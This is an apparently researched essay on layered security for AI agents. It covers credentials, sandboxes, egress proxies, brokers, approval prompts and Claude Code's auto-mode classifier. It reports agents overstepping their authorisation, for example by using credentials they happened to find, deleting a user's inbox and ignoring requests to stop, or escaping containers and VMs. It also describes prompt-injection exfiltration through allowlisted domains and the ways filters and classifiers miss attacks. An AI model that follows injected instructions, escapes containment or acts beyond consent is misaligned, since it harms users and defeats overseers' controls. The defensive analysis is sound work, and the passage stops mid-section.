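# Layered security for AI agents and the risk of a single trusted component

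## What an AI agent holds and the controls placed around it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions in other systems. The model produces a request, such as to read a file or call a web service. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop continues until the task is done. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) also defines an agent as keeping state between turns and planning sequences of actions towards a goal.

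An AI agent needs credentials to act in other systems. These are passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. Anyone who controls the agent or the component that stores its credentials can use them. Companies therefore put several controls around an agent, so that an attacker who gets past one will meet another. This works only if the controls can fail separately. A design with three controls may still rely on one component, such as the server that stores all the keys, and an attacker who takes over that server gets past all three.

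### The refund agent and its credentials

An online shop might use an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads the emails that customers send to the support address, looks up each customer in the shop's database, and issues refunds through Stripe, a payments company. It needs four credentials.

If the shop uses Gmail, the agent gets into the mailbox through OAuth, a standard for giving applications limited access to accounts. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth replaced, in which an application that wanted access to someone's account stored that person's password, typically in clear text. The application got far more access than it needed, and the owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application too. Under OAuth, a shop employee signs in to Google directly and approves a list of permissions,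 known as scopes. Google then issues the agent's software an access token, which gives it those permissions for a limited time. Google may also issue a refresh token, which the software uses to get new access tokens as the old ones expire. The permission these tokens carry is called an OAuth grant. The agent's software never sees the employee's password, but it stores the tokens, which are also worth stealing.

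Google offers one scope for viewing messages and settings, another for sending mail on the user's behalf, and a third for reading, sending and permanently deleting all mail. The refund agent needs only the first. If the shop also wanted it to answer customers, the agent would need a sending scope, and an attacker who controlled it could then write to people in the shop's name.

Stripe's keys vary even more in what they allow. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system with a secret key can do anything in the account, from reading customer data to triggering payouts. A restricted key has a setting of None, Read or Write for each type of resource, and every setting starts at None. The refund agent needs Write for refunds, which lets it issue a refund whether the customer's kettle is broken or works.

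The other two credentials are a database password and a key for the company that runs the language model.

| Credential | What the task needs | What a careless choice would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail tokens | Viewing messages | Reading, sending and permanently deleting all mail |
| Database password | Reading customer records | Changing or deleting records |
| Stripe key | Creating refunds | Any action in the account, including payouts |
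| Model provider's key | Requests to one model, up to a spending limit | Requests to any model, with no limit on the bill |

The Gmail access token is a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The standard's sample access token lasts 3,600 seconds, so someone who copies it can use it for the rest of that hour. Someone who copies the refresh token beside it may have access for a good deal longer. The shop's Stripe key works in much the same way unless the shop restricts where requests may come from.

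### Why text can redirect an agent

A conventional refund script could hold the same Stripe key for years without much trouble. A programmer wrote the conditions for a refund in advance, and the script treats a customer's email as data, so it might search for an order number and ignore the rest. With an agent, the shop's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as text in one input, and the model's output determines the next call to Stripe. A customer can therefore add, below a complaint about a kettle, that the shop's policy has changed and that all of this customer's orders since January now qualify for refunds. If the agent pays out, the customer has obtained the refunds without ever seeing the Stripe key. Text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions in this way is called a prompt injection.

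In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman argues that this weakness comes from the way agents operate and can exist even without a configuration error. Hartman is promoting his own credential broker, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Chu contrasts agents with a model that has no tools or memory. Chu says filters on the input and output cover such a model, because it takes one input and returns one output. This overstates how well filters work, but the consequences do differ, since a chatbot that follows a planted instruction produces bad text, while the refund agent spends money.

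Ordinary programs can go wrong in a related way. In the classic account, *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

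A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to indicate which one each write relied on. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff added the licence. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

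Hartman recounts that as recently as February 2024, two instructors at SANS, a security training organisation, reported a confused deputy in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a service that scans customers' cloud accounts. Under certain conditions, the service could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders.

The refund agent is in a similar position to the compiler, since it acts on a customer's request with the shop's authority. Its position is worse in one respect, because it forms every request through the same model, from text of mixed origin. The compiler's statistics and debugging output served distinct purposes, so a programmer could work out which authority each write should use. Hardy's remedy therefore only partly applies to the agent. The shop could give it a token that only permits a refund for the order an email concerns. That would prevent a mass refund of every order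 since January, but not an undeserved refund for the kettle.

### Sandbox, credential broker, approval gate

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent's code can reach. It is often used with an egress proxy, a server that filters all outbound traffic. (Stripe uses the word "sandbox" for something else, a test account in which no money moves.) A tight sandbox for the refund agent would allow connections only to Gmail, the database, Stripe and the model provider. An injected instruction to upload the customer list to a stranger's website would then fail, but one to issue a refund would go through, because the agent needs Stripe to do its job. The sandbox also doesn't determine who holds the secret key, which may well be in a file inside the sandbox, or whether a particular refund should happen.

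A credential broker keeps the real credentials and either makes authenticated calls for agents or issues them short-lived tokens. With a broker in place, the refund agent's environment contains no long-lived Stripe key, so an injected instruction cannot extract one from it. The broker can also reject requests that fall outside its policy. But an agent influenced by an injected email can still ask for a refund, and because asking for refunds is the agent's job, the broker has no obvious reason to refuse. The broker also doesn't limit what the agent's code can reach by other routes. The Stripe key has moved to the broker, which also holds the secrets of every other agent it serves.

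An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate checker allows it. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes one that can cover refunds. When an action triggers a rule, Stripe interrupts it and creates an approval request for a designated reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the action completes automatically. If the reviewer denies it, Stripe discards the action. The gate lets the reviewer judge whether a particular action should happen, based on the information shown. It does not limit what the code can reach through routes that have no gate, or control who holds the secret.

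An approval rule is harder to bypass when the service enforces it than when the agent's own software does. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a shop can tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and approval rules then apply to that key automatically. The default rules cover refunds, payouts and changes to the account's configuration. Because Stripe enforces these rules on its own side, someone who steals the key still needs a reviewer's approval for those actions. If the confirmation prompt were only in the shop's agent software, the thief could avoid it by calling Stripe directly.

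All three ideas have rough ancestors in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. "Confinement" meant letting a borrowed program use data while preventing the program from releasing it. A "protected subsystem" enclosed data so that other programs could reach it only through designated entry points, much as a broker encloses keys. A "prescript" was a rule that someone had to follow before gaining access, which allowed for human judgement.

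### Theft and misuse

An attacker can exploit a credential through theft or misuse. Theft means obtaining a copy and using it from somewhere else, as when someone copies the Stripe key from a configuration file. Misuse means leaving the credential where it is and getting its holder to use it, as the customer with the kettle does.

A thief who has copied the key no longer needs the agent and can keep using it while the agent is switched off, until the key expires or the shop revokes it. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen key works, and restricting where a key can be used also helps. Stripe lets a shop attach an access policy that accepts a key only from chosen network addresses, and it blocks and reports attempts from elsewhere. Replacing the key stops the thief only once the old key expires. Stripe can keep the old key working for up to seven days to spare its customers downtime, so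 a shop responding to a theft has to choose immediate expiry.

These measures do almost nothing against misuse. The request comes from the right server with a valid key, and its log entry looks like that of any other refund. If the shop replaces the key, the new one goes to the same agent, which still reads the same mailbox. Narrower permissions do help, and so does having a reviewer check the particular refund.

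An attacker who can misuse an agent's key might also steal it, for example by injecting an instruction that gets the agent to read its own configuration file and put the key into an outgoing message. The main benefit of a broker is that it prevents this theft of the long-lived key. The attacker can then obtain only what the broker will grant, and mostly only while the agent remains under the attacker's influence. This protection is lost if the attacker takes over the broker itself. The attacker can then copy the stored credentials of every agent, or leave them in place and have the broker make calls with them.

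### Least privilege, blast radius and the single point of compromise

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is best known for its eight design principles. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces them to a list of five that Saltzer published a year before the paper, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. One of the eight, least privilege, means giving each component only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves fewer programs to audit when misuse of a privilege is suspected. For the refund agent, least privilege means using the restricted Stripe key and the Gmail scope that only allows viewing messages.

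The blast radius of a component is the most damage that its compromise can cause. Least privilege reduces it by narrowing each credential separately, which may not be enough. Hartman points out that an agent can hold suitably narrow credentials for many services and still have a combined reach that nobody would have given to a single conventional program. Chu similarly observes that an agent can cause harm by combining actions that it is authorized to take individually. For example, if the refund agent can look up addresses and also has a scope that lets it answer emails, it can send one customer's address to another customer.

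Defence in depth means placing several controls between an attacker and the asset being protected, so that protection continues if one control fails. The closest of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles is separation of privilege, which they credited to an observation R. Needham made in 1973. A lock that requires two keys, like that on a bank's safe-deposit box, is more robust than a lock that requires one. Once different programs, organisations or people are responsible for the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. The second key adds little protection if both are kept together.

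Two of the other principles have the opposite effect. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and economy of mechanism favours a protective component small enough for people to inspect line by line. A designer who follows both will be tempted to route everything through one compact checkpoint, such as a credential broker or an egress proxy. That checkpoint could then be a single point of compromise, a component that an attacker can take over to defeat the whole design.

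In Chu's model of an agent system, the layers have separate trust boundaries, and Chu's theorem is that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. This seems to favour many layers, but the layers in a real deployment may share a trust boundary. Suppose the shop runs one server that stores the Stripe key, filters the sandbox's outbound traffic and records whether a reviewer has approved each refund. A diagram of the design would show a separate broker, sandbox and gate, but an attacker who takes over the server can copy the key, open the filter and mark any refund as approved. If Stripe enforces the approval rule instead, the attacker still gets the key and the open network, but a person must still approve the refund.

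## Sandboxes and outbound network filters in Anthropic's Claude products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, explains the sandboxes in which the company runs its Claude models as agents. It covers the chat site claude.ai, the programming agent Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Willison (2026), in a short blog post with the same title, welcomed it because few makers of sandboxes document them well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them. But Anthropic's post is the developer's own account, and an outside test in July 2026 qualifies its main conclusion.

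### The container behind claude.ai

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls files, memory and devices. Programs make requests to it through system calls. A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Anthropic notes in its guide to deploying agents securely that a flaw in that kernel could let code escape from an ordinary container. gVisor, an open-source tool, reduces this risk by intercepting system calls and handling most of them itself. Malicious code would have to exploit gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

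When a claude.ai user asks for an analysis of a spreadsheet, the code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for that session. The container cannot access the user's computer, including any passwords or key files stored there. An agent with full control of the container would have the session's files and whatever network access the container allows. To do more, it would have to break out of gVisor into infrastructure that also serves other customers. Anthropic therefore spent most of its preparation on ordinary server security, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

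### The operating-system sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer and needs access to the files there. It launched with approval prompts, but users approved about 93% of them, and in October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox, through the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS and the open-source tool bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox's limits apply to any shell command Claude runs, such as one that starts a project's tests, and to every process that command starts.

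A sandboxed command can write to the project's folder and a temporary directory. It can reach the internet only through an egress proxy, which runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against an allowlist of domains, which starts empty.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the file limits and the network limits need each other. Without the network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Without the file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by editing a start-up file that later runs with the user's full access. Because losing either limit can defeat the other, the two are not independent layers.

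The sandbox leaves credentials where the programmer keeps them, often in ordinary files. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default, including credential files. One such file held the Amazon cloud keys that Claude Code sent out in an internal phishing exercise. Users can block particular files, or mask a credential so that the command receives a placeholder. The proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to approved hosts. With masking, the proxy handles credentials as well as filtering network traffic, so a flaw in it could affect both.

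An agent with full control inside this sandbox could read most of the user's files, change the project, and send data to any allowed domain. It could send a key to any other domain only if the proxy failed.

The default settings leave larger gaps. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead. Local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools, run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. Claude can also ask to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox. Administrators can change these last two defaults.

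The cloud version, Claude Code on the web, keeps credentials further from the sandbox. Programmers use git to send code to sites such as GitHub. Inside the sandbox, git has only a limited credential, which it sends to a proxy outside. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the code is going to the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Someone who took over the sandbox could still push bad code to that branch, but couldn't copy the token.

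### Cowork's virtual machine

A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host, the real computer it runs on. Anthropic chose this stronger boundary for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, which makes approval prompts a poor control. Cowork uses Apple's hypervisor on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows.

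The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside the VM, with access to a settings folder and a workspace folder that the user chose. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. The VM received only a token with reduced permissions for the session, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's other access. Anthropic intended that a hijacked agent could damage only the workspace, at least until the user connected other services.

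Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. It enforces two of them outside the VM's kernel, so they should survive even if the agent gains root access, which gives it full control of the VM. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal. They work inside the VM, so the design depends on the first two against an agent with root access. When Pluto Security examined the VM's disk image, it found no firewall rules and a background program running as root, and concluded that the VM boundary was "doing all the heavy lifting".

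Anthropic later moved the agent loop, the software that passes the model's requests to its tools, from the VM to the host to make Cowork more reliable. Previously, any failure while the VM was starting had made Cowork unusable. After the move, Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. The code that Claude writes continued to run in the VM. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them had to work with databases and other programs there.

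Moving the loop to the host appears to have had a somewhat larger security impact than the "minimal" one Anthropic describes. Anthropic's reason is that the VM still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach, which is a fair description of the code. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a help page as it stood in June 2026, also places Claude's file reads and writes, web fetches and local plugin servers on the host, where a permission system in the application controls them. If a hijacked agent asks the file tool for a document outside the connected folders, only Anthropic's own software can block the request. In the first version, the hypervisor could block it too, and no process outside the VM had the authority to grant the agent an exception.

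### Files sent through an approved domain

Cowork's VM could connect only to domains on an allowlist. The list had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses its models. The API also includes a file storage service.

Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed how an attacker could use this. In its example, the victim connects a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a Word file found online that appears to contain instructions for analysing such documents. The file also contains a prompt injection in white, one-point text. When the victim asks for an analysis, the hidden text instructs Claude to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's storage service, using an attacker's API key included in the text.

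Claude ran the command, and the egress proxy allowed the request because api.anthropic.com was on its list. This sent a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork did not request the victim's approval at any point.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a separate test with a malicious integration guide, PromptArmor also got the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records. The underlying flaw was older than Cowork. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported it in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

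The attacker supplied a key and neither stole nor misused the victim's credentials, so keeping those credentials safe in the keychain did not prevent the attack. The VM's boundary also remained intact. Anthropic's summary is that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated".

Anthropic fixed the flaw with another proxy, this one inside the VM. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so an ordinary egress proxy can read the hostname of a request but not its contents. The new proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with the session token that Anthropic issued to that VM, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

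Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because a request's origin is still known there. Once a Cowork request reaches the company's servers, it is indistinguishable from one sent by any other API customer. However, an agent that became root in the VM might be able to alter or bypass the proxy, and the original filter would still accept anything addressed to api.anthropic.com.

Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function reachable through that domain, rather than as a safe destination, which is how it had thought of entries on its own list. The refund agent's sandbox has the same problem, because it must allow connections to Stripe. An attacker could send an email containing their own Stripe key and injected instructions to save the shop's customer list as records in the attacker's Stripe account. The filter would allow the request because Stripe is an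 approved destination. To stop this, the shop would need a proxy that reads each request and accepts only the shop's own key.

Cowork's fix covers only Anthropic's API. Pluto Security found that the allowlist for business plans also included github.com and several sites that distribute software packages. An attacker can open a GitHub account about as easily as an Anthropic one. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can create a way to send data out.

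### Anthropic's lesson about custom components

Anthropic reports that its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program can make) proved dependable, but that its custom allowlist proxy failed. It advises other developers to be wary of components they build themselves, since the standard tools have survived years of attacks.

Failures in Claude Code's proxy support this advice. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in its network filtering. One made the sandbox allow all outbound traffic when users chose the setting meant to block it. Anthropic fixed this flaw in November 2025.

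The other flaw was that the filter approved a specially written hostname because it ended in an allowed domain, while the operating system used only the beginning, which was the attacker's domain. According to Aonan Guan, who reported the flaw, it had been present since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic says its own team had already found the flaw, and the company released a fix on 31 March 2026. For more than five months, then, a hijacked agent could have sent data past a filter that appeared to be working. Guan criticised Anthropic for not mentioning the flaw in its release notes.

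The software around Cowork's hypervisor also had weaknesses. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one involving the disk image the VM starts from. Several versions of the desktop application checked that the image existed and had the right version marker, but not whether someone had altered it. An attacker who could already run code on the Mac could change the image and so control the VM each time it started.

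These cases show that Anthropic's own components were weak, but they are poor evidence that standard components such as hypervisors are strong, because an attacker who can send data out through an approved domain doesn't need to break the hypervisor. Judging the isolation itself requires deliberately trying to escape it.

### Tests of escape from a sandbox

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built a benchmark to measure how well models can escape from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, which are based on known configuration mistakes and software flaws and rated from one to five for difficulty. In each task, the model ran in a container inside a VM, and the VM held a file that the model could read only by escaping from the container. The researchers told the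 model to escape and, for most tasks, gave it root access in the container, but they did not tell it which weakness they had planted.

The large models did well on the two easiest levels, where the tasks involve common mistakes, such as giving a container excessive privileges, and would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third level, and no model solved any task at the fourth or fifth. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The researchers later updated the paper with tests of several newer models, released within two months of its publication. With a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the original limit, Claude Mythos Preview saturated the benchmark.

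The researchers built a weakness into every task, so the results don't show that models can escape from a correctly configured container. But correct configuration is hard. During development, models found four unintended ways out, two of which used default login credentials in the VM. If specialists can leave such openings in a test of containment, a company setting up an agent in a hurry probably will too.

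Marchand and colleagues' tasks cover Docker and Kubernetes, which are standard container systems. They do not cover any of Anthropic's products or include attempts to escape through a hypervisor. Other research on escape is sparse and uneven. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) places six papers in this category, but some of them measure something else, such as whether an agent will agree to run code already known to be risky.

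The security company Accomplish AI tested Cowork and disclosed the results on 23 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the company's researchers connected a folder to a new session on a Mac and sent one short message. The agent then escaped the VM and read and wrote files across the Mac without a permission prompt. It could reach SSH keys and cloud credentials.

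The escape combined a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel with Anthropic's choice to give Cowork's VM a writable connection to the Mac's entire filesystem. Only root was supposed to use that connection, but the kernel flaw let the agent go from an ordinary user to root. Anthropic had written of the original design that nothing on the host was visible beyond the workspace and the settings folder. In the version that Accomplish AI tested, this protection disappeared once the agent became root.

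The hypervisor did not fail here, which is consistent with Anthropic's lesson, but the Linux kernel did, and it is about as standard as a component can be. The hypervisor's protection also matters little to users if the agent can still read their SSH keys. The keychain kept Cowork's own credentials out of the VM but did not protect keys in ordinary files. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, and the next version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default, where this route does not exist.

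### What isolation hides, and the move to the cloud

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software (EDR) on staff computers to spot malicious activity. EDR cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's VM, because the boundary that contains the agent also keeps EDR out. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring.

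This blind spot can make the VM useful to someone who has already broken into the computer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Armadin, a security company, found a way to run code quietly inside Cowork's VM on Windows. Anthropic replied that the finding did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Such an attacker could do a great deal of harm without Cowork, but working inside the VM would hide their activity from the host's EDR, which might otherwise detect it.

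Anthropic has since moved most Cowork sessions to its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, all new tasks on individual plans have run there since 6 October 2026, and users cannot switch back. Existing business deployments can still use local sessions, and the government edition still uses the local VM.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the cloud design. Each session has a temporary sandbox, and the agent loop is back inside it with the code. All outbound traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. An agent with full control of the sandbox would still face the network filter, and would find only session tokens that expire within hours. The tokens for connected services, such as a user's email account, never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make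 the calls to those services. To get a file from the user's computer, the agent has to ask the desktop application, which gives access only to folders the user has connected.

Running sessions in the cloud is a better design for someone worried about the SSH keys on a laptop. EDR still can't observe the sessions because they now run outside the customer's computers, but Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives administrators activity records, now covers Cowork. An escape from a local VM, however, exposes only one person's computer. Anthropic says cloud sandboxes share no state with each other, but an attacker who escaped from one, or took over the servers that call connected services, might reach the data and accounts of many customers.

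## Approval prompts in Claude Code

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, but someone still has to decide whether to allow a particular action. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it gave that decision to the user. Claude could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, reports that Claude also had to ask before reading files outside the folder it started in. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were programmers, who understand shell commands, including which ones delete files.

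*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined ask for approval while the agent is running.

### What a 93% approval rate measures

Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each one. Its usage data showed that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the figure as 97%.

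Neither figure is an error rate. Suppose a programmer gets 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands, and approves 930. The 70 refusals might include all five dangerous commands or none. Most requests in ordinary programming are to run tests or edit a file the user wanted edited, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But users also reject plans because they would rather do the job another way, so we can't infer from the gap how many dangerous commands they approve.

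To measure how often people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

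The decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole problem if people miss 83% of dangerous commands even before they tire. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and programmers may take more care on their own computers. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, Claude Code users would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did before the prompts offered much protection.

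### Fewer prompts, and users who stop reading them

The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because commands inside it no longer needed approval. The user still gets a prompt when a command tries to reach a new domain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why asking less often might make people safer. It treats attention as limited and compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred and is approving everything by the time a malicious action appears near the end. That comparison is a thought experiment, and the 84% figure measures only the drop in prompts, so neither shows that users made fewer mistakes.

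Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts, leaving themselves less protected. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to act without asking.

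Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but interrupt Claude more often while it is working. A favourable reading is that they have learned to watch the whole run and step in when it goes wrong, because it is hard to tell from a single command whether the work is going well.

On an unfavourable reading, users who interrupt Claude instead of approving each action have replaced a check before the action with one that comes after it has started. An interruption can stop Claude from rewriting a tenth file badly, but it can't retrieve a key that Claude has already sent to another computer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop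 when she told it to.

Both readings fit the data, since Anthropic's figures don't show whether the interruptions came before any harm. The favourable reading is more plausible when the user can undo the agent's work. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write longer commands and users run several agents at once.

### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which another model makes most of these decisions for the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and searches go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them through version control. That model, a classifier, allows or blocks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode ignores the user's broadest allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would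 let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.

The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no judgement, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, it reconsiders with step-by-step reasoning. It sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages Claude has read, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A separate scanner checks that material and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

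When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

### How well auto mode works

Anthropic published three measurements in March and more in August, including a test with attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Between those releases, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the first independent evaluation.

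| Tester | Actions tested | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, August | The 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – |
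| Apollo Research for Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |

An overeager action is one where Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of these actions is based on the 52 in the table, of which the classifier missed about nine. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any harmful action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same set to tune the fast judgement.

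The 17% miss rate partly reflects a choice to block fewer harmless actions. The fast judgement alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower reasoning cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

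Ji and colleagues tested this weakness with 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target often isn't, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. Claude took 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. For example, Claude could cancel someone else's job by deleting it from the file that listed the jobs, even though the classifier would have blocked the equivalent command. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review.

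These results and Anthropic's 17% can both be right. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and real projects may rarely keep a live list of jobs in an editable file. But their test shows how much the miss rate depends on the kind of request.

The August results look better, though some are weak evidence of how well auto mode itself works. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Apollo's 7%, down from 12%, covers both attacks that Anthropic had studied while improving the classifier and attacks it had never seen.

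In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused six, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that got past the classifier tended to get past people as well, so the person added much less than an independent check would have.

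Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026, starting with its individual and Team plans. Users can still choose Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Willison objected at the launch that protections relying on AI are inherently unpredictable, and said he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections much more. In its account of its containment measures, Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

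The change of default also weakens one of Wang and colleagues' two arguments for keeping people involved, which was that none of their 21 systems relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code now comes fairly close to doing so. Their other argument is harder to dismiss, that some of what makes an action acceptable is known only to the user and a better model cannot supply it. The classifier's most common mistake, which was about consent, is consistent with this.

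### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

An approval prompt can only protect against what happens after it appears. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before starting work in it, but between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had agreed to anything.

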